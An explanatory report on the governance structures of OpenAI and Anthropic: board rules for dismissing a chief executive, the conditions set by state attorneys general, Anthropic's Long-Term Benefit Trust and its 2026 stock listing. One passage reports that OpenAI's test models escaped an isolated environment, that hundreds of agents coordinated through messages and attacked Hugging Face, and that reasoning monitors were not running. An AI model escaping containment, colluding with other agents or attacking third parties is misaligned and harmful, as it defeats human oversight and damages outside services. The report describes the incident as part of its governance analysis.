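The restructuring also changed the directors' duties. In 2023 they owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission alone, but the Group's directors must balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests, except on questions of safety and security. If the 2023 dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, as the later review found, directors facing the same facts today would have to weigh investors' financial interests unless they could show that the chief executive's lack of candour was itself a safety issue. Toner told the executives in 2023 that OpenAI's destruction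 could be consistent with its mission, a position that would be much harder for a Group director to defend.

### Replacing directors to get round the rule

The Foundation cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can change which directors vote on the dismissal. Vice Chancellor Noble recommended this approach in *Gorman v. Salamone*. The Foundation's power over directors comes from the Group's charter, so a two-thirds rule in the bylaws cannot take it away.

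Suppose that, with the boards as they stood in September 2026, five of the Group's eight outside directors want to dismiss Altman and three refuse. The five are one vote short of two-thirds. They also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter can vote, and with his support they have six of ten votes. If a simple majority is enough there, they can remove the three who refuse from the Group's board. That leaves Altman and the five who support dismissal, who now have more than the two-thirds they need. If only four outside directors were in favour, the Foundation's vote would be tied at five to five and the plan would fail. Going through the Foundation therefore reduces the number of outside directors needed from six to five, provided Kolter joins them.

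The attorneys general required OpenAI, within a year, to add a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, which would widen the gap. The Group's board would then have seven outsiders, five of whom would have to agree to dismiss the chief executive. But if both Foundation-only directors supported the dismissal, they would need only four of the seven to reach six votes on the Foundation's board and remove the other three.

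Drecksler does not mention a supermajority requirement for amending the two-thirds rule in the bylaws. If a simple majority is enough, five of the Group's nine directors could repeal the rule and then dismiss Altman.

A surprise removal would be difficult by either route because Altman sits on both boards, as would any outsiders who supported him. If the 48-hour notice rule in the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws still applies, the people the Foundation meant to remove would have two days to lobby colleagues, call investors and address the staff.

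### What the attorneys general required

Both states agreed not to object to the restructuring if certain conditions were met, but neither formally approved it. Each state's document lists its conditions in about twenty paragraphs. The California Attorney General can enforce the terms in San Francisco's Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

The strongest condition is that the Group's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This departs from directors' ordinary duty in a public benefit corporation. The critics at Not For Private Gain called the provision a critical requirement but regretted that it did not cover other areas where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

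The effect of this condition depends on how the mission is defined. According to Fried and Reiter, the Group's charter defines it as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, loosely AI with broadly human-level abilities, "benefits all of humanity". The word "safely" appears only in a separate sentence about what else the company may do. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* notes that the nonprofit's 2023 mission statement included the word but its tax filing for 2024 dropped it. A director who sincerely believed that rapid release benefits humanity could vote for a risky product while considering only the mission. The duty bars directors from considering investors' profit but does not specify how much risk to accept.

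The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the Group gives the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, currently Carnegie Mellon professor Kolter, must sit on the Foundation's board and not the Group's. He can attend all Group board and committee meetings and receives the same information as Group directors.

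OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the Group, a change to its mission, a material cut to the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice gives the attorney general time to investigate, with outside experts at the Foundation's expense, and to sue, but it does not give the state a veto. The list omits the rule for dismissing the chief executive, so changing that rule alone would not seem to require notice under this clause unless it materially reduced the Class N rights.

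A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the Group's own board decides who qualifies. The Group must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs without charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Group must publish a report on its mission every year, and directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties.

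Finally, within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to be serving only on the Foundation's board. The California wording refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI described the step as an existing Foundation director leaving the Group's board, so a newly recruited outsider might not satisfy the literal terms. Not For Private Gain, however, had asked for a new appointee with relevant expertise. By September, OpenAI had added two directors, each serving on both boards, and had named nobody to the Foundation's board alone. It is unclear whether it did so before the deadline.

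### The Foundation's powers in 2026

The clearest evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a September review of OpenAI's compliance, found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the delays happened. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the testimony does not show that it has used its powers under the new agreements.

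On July 21 of that year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the review, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart managed to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, staff patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company's monitors, which read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests.

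A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. The committee's wider authority to oversee development and require safety measures could have applied, but only if someone had told the members what was happening, and it is unknown whether anyone did. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing as an unreleased model, Astra, approached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. It announced on August 18 that it would slow its training and add safeguards, and it restarted its largest training run on August 28. *Not For Private Gain* attributes the pause to the company and describes no role for the committee in ordering it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, makes a separate Safety Advisory Group responsible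 for judging when a model has crossed a threshold. The pause is therefore evidence that OpenAI can stop its own work, but not that the Foundation made it do so. At the time of the review, OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and the review found no public sign of dedicated staff to help them supervise the Group. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The safety researchers may work in the Group, but the agreements also make the Foundation responsible for checking their work, and a committee with no analysts of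 its own has to rely largely on the company's account of it.

OpenAI has published neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". An advocacy group's review asked, for instance, whether the committee had considered OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The review rated the Group "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty because of the summer's incidents. That rating is not a regulator's finding, and a serious accident does not by itself prove that directors weighed profit.

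### The overlapping boards

In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the Group's board, so the Foundation's directors are largely judging themselves when they consider whether the Group's directors are serving the mission.

OpenAI defends the arrangement as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and the business advance together. It also presents the restructuring as necessary to compete. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the nonprofit would control the new company and own a significant part of it. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI also argued in the letter that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit's role. On this view, a Foundation with $130 billion in stock and the power to appoint every director can do more for the mission than a nonprofit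 that controls a company short of money.

The events of 2023 offer some support for shared boards. The directors at the time complained that they heard about important matters late or from outside the company, and a Foundation board that never attended the Group's meetings could have the same problem. But Kolter attends the Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors without being one of them, so OpenAI could keep a separate Foundation board informed in the same way.

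The critics' main objection is that the Foundation's power to remove directors has little force if the same people sit on both boards. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise Not For Private Gain's campaign, made this point to Obsolete. Another former employee, Todor Markov, saw some protection in the directors' legal duty to the mission, because it gives the attorneys general grounds to act if the Foundation neglects its role. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as people who largely defer to Altman. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) had already called a repeat of the 2023 dismissal possible in theory but "extremely unlikely". The columnist Parmy Olson agreed in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), writing that there was little chance of "another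 dramatic termination".

Critics also point to the directors' business interests. Obsolete relayed watchdog groups' findings that Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could gain from its commercial success. Not For Private Gain added that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. That makes five of the eight outside directors on the Group's board. The Foundation has its own financial interest, because its warrant pays out only after very rapid growth. Critics fear this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

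Commercial interests do not necessarily protect Altman. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* reported in April 2026 that some shareholders had privately questioned whether he should lead OpenAI through a stock market listing and had suggested Taylor as a successor. Taylor publicly praised Altman, and the largest investors said they supported him. Altman owns no direct stake in OpenAI, so he has no stockholder votes of his own. Directors with close ties to business might well dismiss a chief executive whom investors saw as a liability. They seem less likely to dismiss one who neglected the mission while making investors rich, the situation the Foundation's powers are supposed to address. Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure, in which directors who answer to nobody harm both the investors and the mission.

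The Foundation's board chose the overlap between the two boards and could appoint different Group directors at any time. The attorneys general required only two Foundation directors to be from outside the Group's board. On a Foundation board of ten, those two cannot outvote the other eight, but they can decide a vote when the eight are divided.

### A stock market listing

In April 2026, Mint described OpenAI as heading for a stock market listing that year at a valuation of around $850 billion. By September, Not For Private Gain cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. It knew of no amendment to the Group's charter since the restructuring, or any event that would have required notice to the attorneys general. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after a listing.

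Nothing in the conditions ends those rights when the Group lists its shares. New investors could press for weaker terms, but the Foundation would have to agree and give 21 days' notice of any material cut to the Class N rights. The Group would probably be a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder, here the Foundation, has over half the votes for directors. Stock exchanges exempt controlled companies from some rules on independent directors, but the state agreements would still require a majority of directors to be independent.

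A listing would also make it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and mission. At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake they need would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million.

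## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the vote that can override it

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and by November 2023 they had given Anthropic a different structure from OpenAI's. Stockholders elect some of its directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the others. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to make the board answer to the company's public purpose as well as to its investors. However, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic has stockholders, and a large enough majority of them could change the Trust or take away its powers without the trustees' consent.

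### Class T stock and the phase-in

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents of its Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic redesigned it in the meantime. When the Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. There are few Class T shares, and they are worth almost nothing as an investment, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic draft the arrangement. The shares let the Trust elect and remove a set number of directors.

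The number of directors the Trust could elect began at one out of five and rose to two and then three. The increase to three was to come on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. The fundraising condition was met first. TIME, which reviewed the incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that the Trust would be able to elect two directors from that July and three from November, so the board must have made its determination around March 2024.

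Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. It wanted time to correct an experimental design, and it thought a young company worked best when it had few people to satisfy, while a larger one affected more outsiders and needed more checks. The same amendment created a board seat for the Series C and later investors, so the investors who had to accept the Trust also gained a director.

The board later grew to seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the LessWrong forum, reports that common stockholders elected two directors, holders of voting preferred stock elected one, and the Trust elected four. The post appeared in October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic listed its shares.

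### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but the trustees make the choice. A separate administrative trustee, an institution in Delaware, exists mainly to keep the Trust under Delaware law.

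Because trustees serve one-year terms, they review one another often, and the Trust must keep finding and re-electing people who will do a demanding job with no stake in the company, or its seats will soon be vacant.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", a type that Delaware law permits and that has no beneficiaries. Most trusts have named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The trust's purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty is broader than the one OpenAI's nonprofit directors had in 2023.

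### Powers and limits

The trustees can elect directors and remove those they elected. Under an agreement with the company, they can also request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although Anthropic may withhold material to protect customers' confidences or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. OpenAI's directors learned of important matters late, and the agreement could help the trustees avoid this if they know what to ask for.

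The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies on the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. His post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes a clause that requires five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sells or transfers stock carrying at least 50% of the total voting power. In that time the trustees could replace some or all of their directors, and the new directors could try to stop the deal. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he said he did not know what downsides that would have for the company.

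The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. After OpenAI's crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trustees could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once they had appointed three of five directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found the same limit in the prospectus for the 2026 listing. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to elect directors willing to vote for one, the indirect route that Vice Chancellor Noble recommended to Gorman. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see events like those at OpenAI happening at Anthropic too.

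According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. The Trust's three directors would have been a majority of a five-member board but only 60% of it, so on those matters they would have needed a fourth vote or the investors' director's approval. Anthropic dropped this rule from its charter before October 2026, though loops thought that another unpublished contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

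The charter also lets the chief executive break ties on the board, so the trustees lose control of the board while one of the Trust's seats is empty. With all seven seats filled, the four Trust directors can outvote the other three. If one of the four leaves, the board may split three to three, and the chief executive's side then wins. The trustees can regain control by electing a replacement, which doesn't require stockholder approval.

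### The vote that could change the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic said that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent if "sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed, and that the required majorities would grow as the Trust gained power, but it did not say how large they were. The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained contains figures. Amending the clauses on the Trust required a vote that the charter calls the "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders could reach through one combined vote or through separate votes of three groups. The required percentages changed in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

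| Route | Group voting | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined vote | All stock with general voting rights, leaving out Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Separate votes (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |

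Every requirement rose except the Series A figure, which fell very slightly, from a majority to "at least fifty percent", because an exact half is now enough.

A charter amendment also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, including at least two of the Trust's three. On a board of seven, it means six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. Trustees who saw such a vote coming could replace any of their directors who supported it. Section 242 also protects the Class T stock through a separate class vote, in which the Trust would be the only voter.

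This makes it hard to see how stockholders could have used the charter to act without the trustees. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's 2023 description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to this clause, and he suggested that the company might have meant the trust agreement, which it has not published. He also found two of the charter's articles hard to reconcile. One set out how to amend the Trust's powers, while the other seemed to protect those powers for as long as the Class T stock existed, which would be until the Trust chose to convert it.

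Anthropic amended the charter in the weeks before October 2026. In the new version, loops found no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. The stock could be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the consent of the Trust and a supermajority of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement. The two readings differ on whether the charter had its own override, which may be due to the amendment or to how each writer read a dense document. On both readings, the charter alone did not let stockholders remove the Trust over its objection.

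The lawyers' account supports that inference. Morley and colleagues wrote that important changes to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company could all be made in the same three ways. First, the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board. Third, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees. The second option presumably expired because trustees who had chosen most of the directors could otherwise have rewritten the rules with their own appointees.

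Stockholders could defeat the Trust through an override in the trust agreement, without changing the Trust's stock or amending the charter. They might, for example, vote to choose the trustees themselves or to tell the trustees how to vote. The Class T stock would still elect a majority of the board, but the stockholders would control how it was voted. The thresholds in the trust agreement are probably the same as those in the 2024 charter, since the lawyers called the rules "harmonized", but outsiders can't confirm this from the documents Anthropic has published.

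The override changed again with the listing in November 2026, when the founders also received a Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote.

### Who could reach 85%

To see how the two routes work, suppose that a company's seven founders hold 20 of every 100 votes, split evenly among them. Employees and other holders of common stock have 15, Series A investors have 5, and later investors with voting preferred stock have 60.

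If the investors want to remove the Trust and the founders want to keep it, the investors have 65 votes, or 80 if every employee joins them. Removal requires 85, so the founders can block it with their 20 votes. The investors cannot use the separate votes of the three groups either, because one group consists only of founders.

If founders and investors agree, they do not need to reach the 85% figure. Six of the seven founders, half of the Series A stock and three-quarters of the later preferred stock are enough to pass the separate votes, though together they have only about 65 of the 100 votes. This route requires none of the employees' 15 votes. Two dissenting founders could block it, because the remaining five hold 71% of the founders' stock and the rule requires 75%. An investor or group of investors with more than a quarter of the later preferred stock could also block it.

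Anthropic's actual figures are less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of the company shortly before the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, shows that the founders' holdings were almost equal, at between 241 million and 245 million shares each, including some stock options. If every share had a vote, seven stakes of 2% would carry 14% of the votes, one point short of 15%.

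Some shares had no votes, which would raise the founders' proportion of the votes. If non-voting stock made up more than about 7% of the company and all the founders' stock could vote, their 14% would have exceeded 15% of the votes, enough to block a combined vote on their own. But this estimate is sensitive to rounding. If "about 2%" really meant 1.5%, the founders would have had 10.5% of the company, and non-voting stock would have had to exceed 30% of the total for them to block the vote.

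In 2024 Stein-Perlman tried to work out who held the votes and concluded that he could not do so from public information. He wrote in the discussion below *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that some Series C shares could vote and others could not, and that he could not tell which investors held which. He was also unsure how to treat the large investments by Amazon and Google. Issuing new stock could also change the vote totals. According to loops, a simple majority of the board could issue more of the shares the charter had already authorised, although issuing some kinds without approval from the investors' director triggered protections against dilution.

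Despite these gaps, the voting rules suggest that the trustees were safe in a dispute with either investors or founders as long as the other side supported them. Investors alone could not use the separate votes, and the founders could block the combined vote or come close to doing so. The founders alone could not override the Trust because they needed the preferred stockholders.

The trustees would have been in danger if they had done something that both the founders and the investors hated, such as dismissing a popular founder through their directors. Altman's allies at OpenAI in 2023 had no vote and had to persuade the directors to leave. A similar alliance of founders and investors at Anthropic could have formally changed the Trust, if the vote worked as the lawyers described. The trustees' best hope would have been a split among the founders, or a dismissal whose reasons convinced some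 large investors.

There are arguments for letting investors override the Trust. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said that few people get something like this right the first time. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor whose paper with Reiter was covered in Fortune, argues that an overseer nobody can correct may hurt both investors and its own mission.

### The charge that the Trust is powerless

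In May 2024, before he had the charter, Stein-Perlman asked whether the Trust had any real power. He argued on AI Lab Watch that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that no outsider could judge its power without knowing the size of the supermajority required. Amazon and Google might hold enough stock to make that supermajority easy to reach. Even an unused override could matter, because trustees who knew that investors could remove their powers might avoid doing anything investors disliked. He also took Anthropic's silence about the percentage as evidence, because he could hardly imagine how publishing it would hurt the company much unless it was embarrassing.

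The charter partly settled this, because a threshold of 75%, rising to 85%, is high, and the extra board vote made amending the charter even harder. Stein-Perlman called the absence of anything bad in the charter "a small positive update" and, after looking into the shareholdings, tentatively described the threshold as "super reasonable". His inference from secrecy was inaccurate for that clause. The deterrence argument still holds, since it requires only that the trustees believe investors and founders might unite against them.

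Stein-Perlman had also worried about who could enforce the trust agreement. The lawyers had written that the company could, as could groups of stockholders who had held a large enough share of the equity for long enough. He first saw this as a simple way for investors to undermine the trustees. Someone independent of Anthropic later told him that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He reported this as good news but said he had not verified it.

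That explanation fits the legal form. A trust without beneficiaries needs someone who can sue the trustees, and Delaware's purpose trust statute lets the trust agreement say who. The arrangement is still one-sided, because the company and its investors can sue if trustees neglect the commercial part of the purpose, but nothing the lawyers described lets the public sue if trustees neglect the rest. A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post asked whether the trustees had a positive duty to make sure Anthropic earned a profit. The published summaries do not settle this, and the answer would affect how much trouble a group of investors could cause in court.

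Anthropic's staff have defended the Trust mostly by pointing to its formal powers. In an online exchange in 2025, one employee called it "simply false" that the company's leaders controlled appointments to the board. The employee wrote that the Trust's stock could elect a majority of the board, and that this could change only with the Trust's approval or through extremely difficult amendments. The employee also complained that outsiders had badly misread who held which kind of share, and that most people in these debates did not understand how boards normally work.

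A critic in the exchange accepted that the Trust had strong legal control but doubted that it used it. He thought that the trustees relied heavily on advice from Anthropic's leaders, and that the directors they had chosen were busy technology executives without expertise in AI safety. He also objected to the reassurances that Anthropic's general counsel had given investors during the OpenAI crisis. He argued that an institution's power depends partly on whether people believe in it, so telling investors that the Trust could not cause an upheaval weakened it. The employee replied that the resulting TIME article was wrong on several points, including its suggestion that Trust-appointed directors would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board, although their stakes in the company were likely to be very different from the chief executive's.

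The critic suggested some remedies that would not require amending the charter. The Trust could hire its own staff, and at least one trustee could work full time. A safety researcher whom Anthropic could not dismiss could report directly to the trustees. Amodei could tell employees that if the board tried to remove him, he would not manoeuvre against it and neither should they. Employee loyalty did more than any clause to return Altman to his job, so such a promise might matter more than a change of several percentage points in the override threshold, though it would be easy to break.

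*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the LessWrong version of Stein-Perlman's original post, includes his remark that the Trust has to be able to act against people with enormous sums at stake, and that a trust agreement could fail to ensure this even if nobody drafting it meant to sabotage it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and describes the Trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

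Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, and loops notes that the Trust does not have to make public filings. The Investors' Rights Agreement was also private. The 2024 charter relied on a voting agreement to define who counted as a "Founder" in the separate votes, and a commenter noticed that the Class T stock might also be subject to that agreement. If it were, somebody other than the trustees might have a say in how the Trust votes. No one has shown that the stock is subject to the agreement. Stein-Perlman had proposed letting an outsider read the trust agreement in confidence and publish an opinion on it.

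### Appointments to the board

The Trust was slow to use its main power. It was due to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic announced the appointment of Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, only in May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in May 2025, when the Trust had already been entitled to three of the five seats for six months.

| Director | Joined the board | Who elected the director |
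|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Founder | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Founder | Common stockholders, according to loops |
| Yasmin Razavi | 2023 | Preferred stockholders |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 (left May 2026) | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | The Trust, according to loops |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | The Trust |

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. By then the Trust had been able to elect a majority for about 17 months. In the 2025 exchange, the Anthropic employee had denied that there was a deadline and said it was fine to take a few months to find the right person. Another participant pointed out that a well-run body might keep a list of emergency appointees while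 waiting for better candidates, which is possible, though an inactive body would look the same from outside.

Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan were three of the four directors in the April majority, but the fourth is uncertain. It might be Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, although the announcement of his appointment in February did not mention the Trust. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who reviewed the record on LessWrong in 2026, first assumed it was Liddell, then thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. In October, loops listed Liddell as one of the Trust's directors. If Kingston's second guess was right, the Trust's majority in April included a founder who reported to the chief executive the board was supposed to supervise.

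The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps left the board on May 22. That left six directors, three from the Trust and three from the stockholders. His seat was still vacant on October 7. During those months, the chief executive's casting vote could have decided any disagreement between the two groups.

### Vacancies among the trustees

The Trust also had trouble keeping its seats filled. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left in April 2024 before going to lead the US government's AI Safety Institute. Neither had been replaced by mid-2024, so three trustees held the power to choose directors as the phase-in reached its final stages. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in June 2025.

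In January 2026 the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and said that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Anthropic (2026) said the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", which matches the 2023 rules. Later in the year Kingston listed only three trustees, not including Cuéllar: Shah, Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. He wondered whether investors had used their supermajority to shrink the Trust, but he offered no evidence, and the Trust had vacancies before, which suggests a more ordinary explanation.

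The change in membership may matter more than the number. Christiano researched AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Kingston thought the 2026 trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well and the risk of losing control of AI systems less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book on that risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these may be well suited to choosing competent directors, but they would probably depend more on Anthropic's own researchers when deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release.

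### Safety decisions

The trustees influence safety decisions mainly through advice. The Anthropic employee wrote in 2025 that the company consulted them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The company also gave them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. The board, which the employee described as controlled by the Trust, made the final decision on the policy.

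That description did not fit the board on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April, according to the company. Consultation allowed the trustees to object to the change but not to veto it, and their views on it are not public. They could have had a majority in February by filling their seats earlier, but the directors they chose might not have voted to keep the pause commitment.

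Trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of its Mythos model in 2026. Advice can matter a great deal when executives respect the adviser, but this report doesn't establish whether the trustees influenced the company or it already agreed with them. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, credits the Trust with a firmer power, the right to request outside review of the company's risk reports. If that is correct, the trustees can get a second opinion without relying on Anthropic's staff, which would partly make up for having few technical experts of their own.

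On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that precedes a listing. NDTV Profit reported that the prospectus gave the Trust's directors a majority of the board's authorised seats, which include any that are vacant.

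## Anthropic's stock market listing: the founders' share and succession rules

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The listing gave the founders a guaranteed majority of the votes on most matters that stockholders decide, which they had lacked while the company was private. The Trust kept its right to elect most of the board.

Anthropic added the founders' majority late. Fortune reported that the company filed its first draft prospectus confidentially on June 1. That draft had no founder share and left control with the Trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compared the seven drafts Anthropic eventually released. On August 18, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing extra votes for Amodei and his co-founders to help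 insulate them from outside shareholders. By late September the founders' share was in a draft Reuters saw, and on October 26 Anthropic published it.

### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | Right to profits | Vote on general stockholder matters | Part in choosing directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | Yes | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Votes on the directors the Trust does not elect |
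| F | Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% | Votes on the directors the Trust does not elect |
| T | The Trust | No | Generally none | Elects and removes a majority of the board's authorised seats |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | None, but votes on limited special matters | No general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one | No general vote |

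NDTV Profit and Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describe Anthropic's less familiar Class N and Class E stock. Class N is ordinary stock without voting rights, and Google and Amazon hold some of it. It generally converts to Class A when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Class E goes to employees almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and it expires when Class F does. Employees who give stock away would normally lose its votes, so Class E probably exists to let them keep a say on the special matters.

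In 2024 TIME asked whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of the $7 billion Anthropic had raised in the previous year. The two companies cannot use their Class N stock to vote against the founders or the Trust, but they can still apply pressure as suppliers of computing power, as Microsoft could with OpenAI in 2023.

### Who votes the founders' share

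Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and a majority decides. Any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The two Amodeis need two other members' votes for a majority. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, has no vote in Founder LLC, although the prospectus says he is "often referred to as a co-founder".

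If the founders cannot produce a majority, the Class F share generally follows the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes cast favour a proposal and 40% oppose it, the Class F share also splits 60 to 40, so the Class A majority prevails. The fallback requires a quorum, and some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, so the public would decide only if a founder abstained, stayed away or left.

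The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Anthropic calculates the number on the date it sets for each vote, so that it equals 50.1% of the total. Judging by the founders' percentages, there were about 7.5 billion Class A shares after the offering, so the one Class F share carried slightly more than 7.5 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the Class F share gains about a billion votes. It counts for more than 50.1% of the votes cast because some investors don't vote. If holders of 80% of the Class A stock take part, Founder LLC casts 55.7% of the votes.

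The founders' own shares come on top of this. The holdings that Financial Express lists for the seven total 1.70 billion Class A shares, including some options and stock units. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, which left the seven with 1.68 billion, or about 22% of the Class A stock (about 3.2% each). Their share of the whole company is smaller, closer to 14% based on The Next Web's estimate of Dario Amodei's stake, because the company total also includes the partners' non-voting shares.

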